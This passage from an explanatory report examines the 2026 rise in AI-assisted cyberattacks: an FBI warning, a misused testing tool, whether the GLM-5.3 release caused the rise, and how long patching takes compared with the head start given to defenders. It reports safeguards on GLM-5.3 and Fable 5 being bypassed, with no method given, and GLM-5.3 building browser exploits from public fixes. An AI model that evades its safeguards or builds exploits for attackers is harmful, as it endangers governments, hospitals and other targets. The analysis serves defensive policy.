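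The FBI warned on December 5 that attackers had been running automated campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. "Super Intelligence" in the title of its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), is the Trump administration's term for AI. The notice includes no victims' names or incident count. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

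The warning focused on a free security-testing tool that attackers had begun to misuse within weeks of its July release. The tool disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but people already had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 of the tool's control panels visible online by November 24. Of these, 90% first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

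### Why no single release explains the rise

GLM-5.3 is an obvious possible cause of the rise because it came out in August and the NCSC dates the rise from September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. They concluded that it had significantly increased the hacking ability available to attackers, though they work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the model's developer.

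However, attackers also began misusing the free testing tool in August, and they could run such tools with other open-weight models or resold access. A developer cannot separate these possible causes using its own records, because it sees misuse only of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes of Anthropic. Investigators may also be finding more AI-assisted attacks because they now know what to look for. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers another explanation, that AI translation made Japanese companies easier targets for foreign criminals. Many models can translate, so withholding one with exceptional hacking skill would not have prevented this.

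For the same reason, the rise in attacks is not evidence that Project Glasswing failed.

### Who could have been protected in time

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after giving selected defenders Mythos Preview, and researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days. Zhipu had launched GLM-5.3 by August 17, 19 weeks after the restricted release, and Fasano and colleagues treated its arrival as the end of the head start. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 somewhat further behind than this implies. AISI considered Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 30 weeks after the restricted release, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5.

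The following example compares those dates with the time needed to find a flaw, fix it and install the patch. Suppose defenders find a flaw two weeks after getting Mythos Preview. A browser maker releases a patch a week later, while other developers take the full 90 days that maintainers usually get. The time for half of the remaining unpatched systems to install the patch is 2 days for browsers (an assumption), 45 days for ordinary computer programs, and 232 days for network equipment (based on one Cisco flaw).

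| Where the flaw is | Still vulnerable on June 9 (week 9) | On August 17 (week 19) | On November 4 (week 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Ordinary computer program | All | 65% | 19% |
| Network equipment | All | 92% | 73% |
| Software with no patch yet | All | All | All |

The last row includes many of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Most of the reported flaws still had no known patch two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so even careful users of that software had no fix to install.

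In the example, writing the patch a day sooner helps as much as adding a day to the head start. If developers took 30 days instead of 90, the share of ordinary computers still vulnerable on August 17 would fall from 65% to 26%. For network equipment, the share would fall only from 92% to 77%, because most of the delay there comes from installation.

Attackers could also study the published patches. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but not yet in a release. Such exploits can briefly put even users of a self-updating browser at risk, and they can put owners of network equipment at risk for months.

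Those owners could partly protect themselves before a patch. A hospital could use the 30 weeks to take unnecessary systems off the internet and remove old accounts. These steps would not fix a flaw in its router, but they could keep many attackers from reaching the flaw, and would help against the ordinary mistakes behind most of the attacks the NCSC saw.
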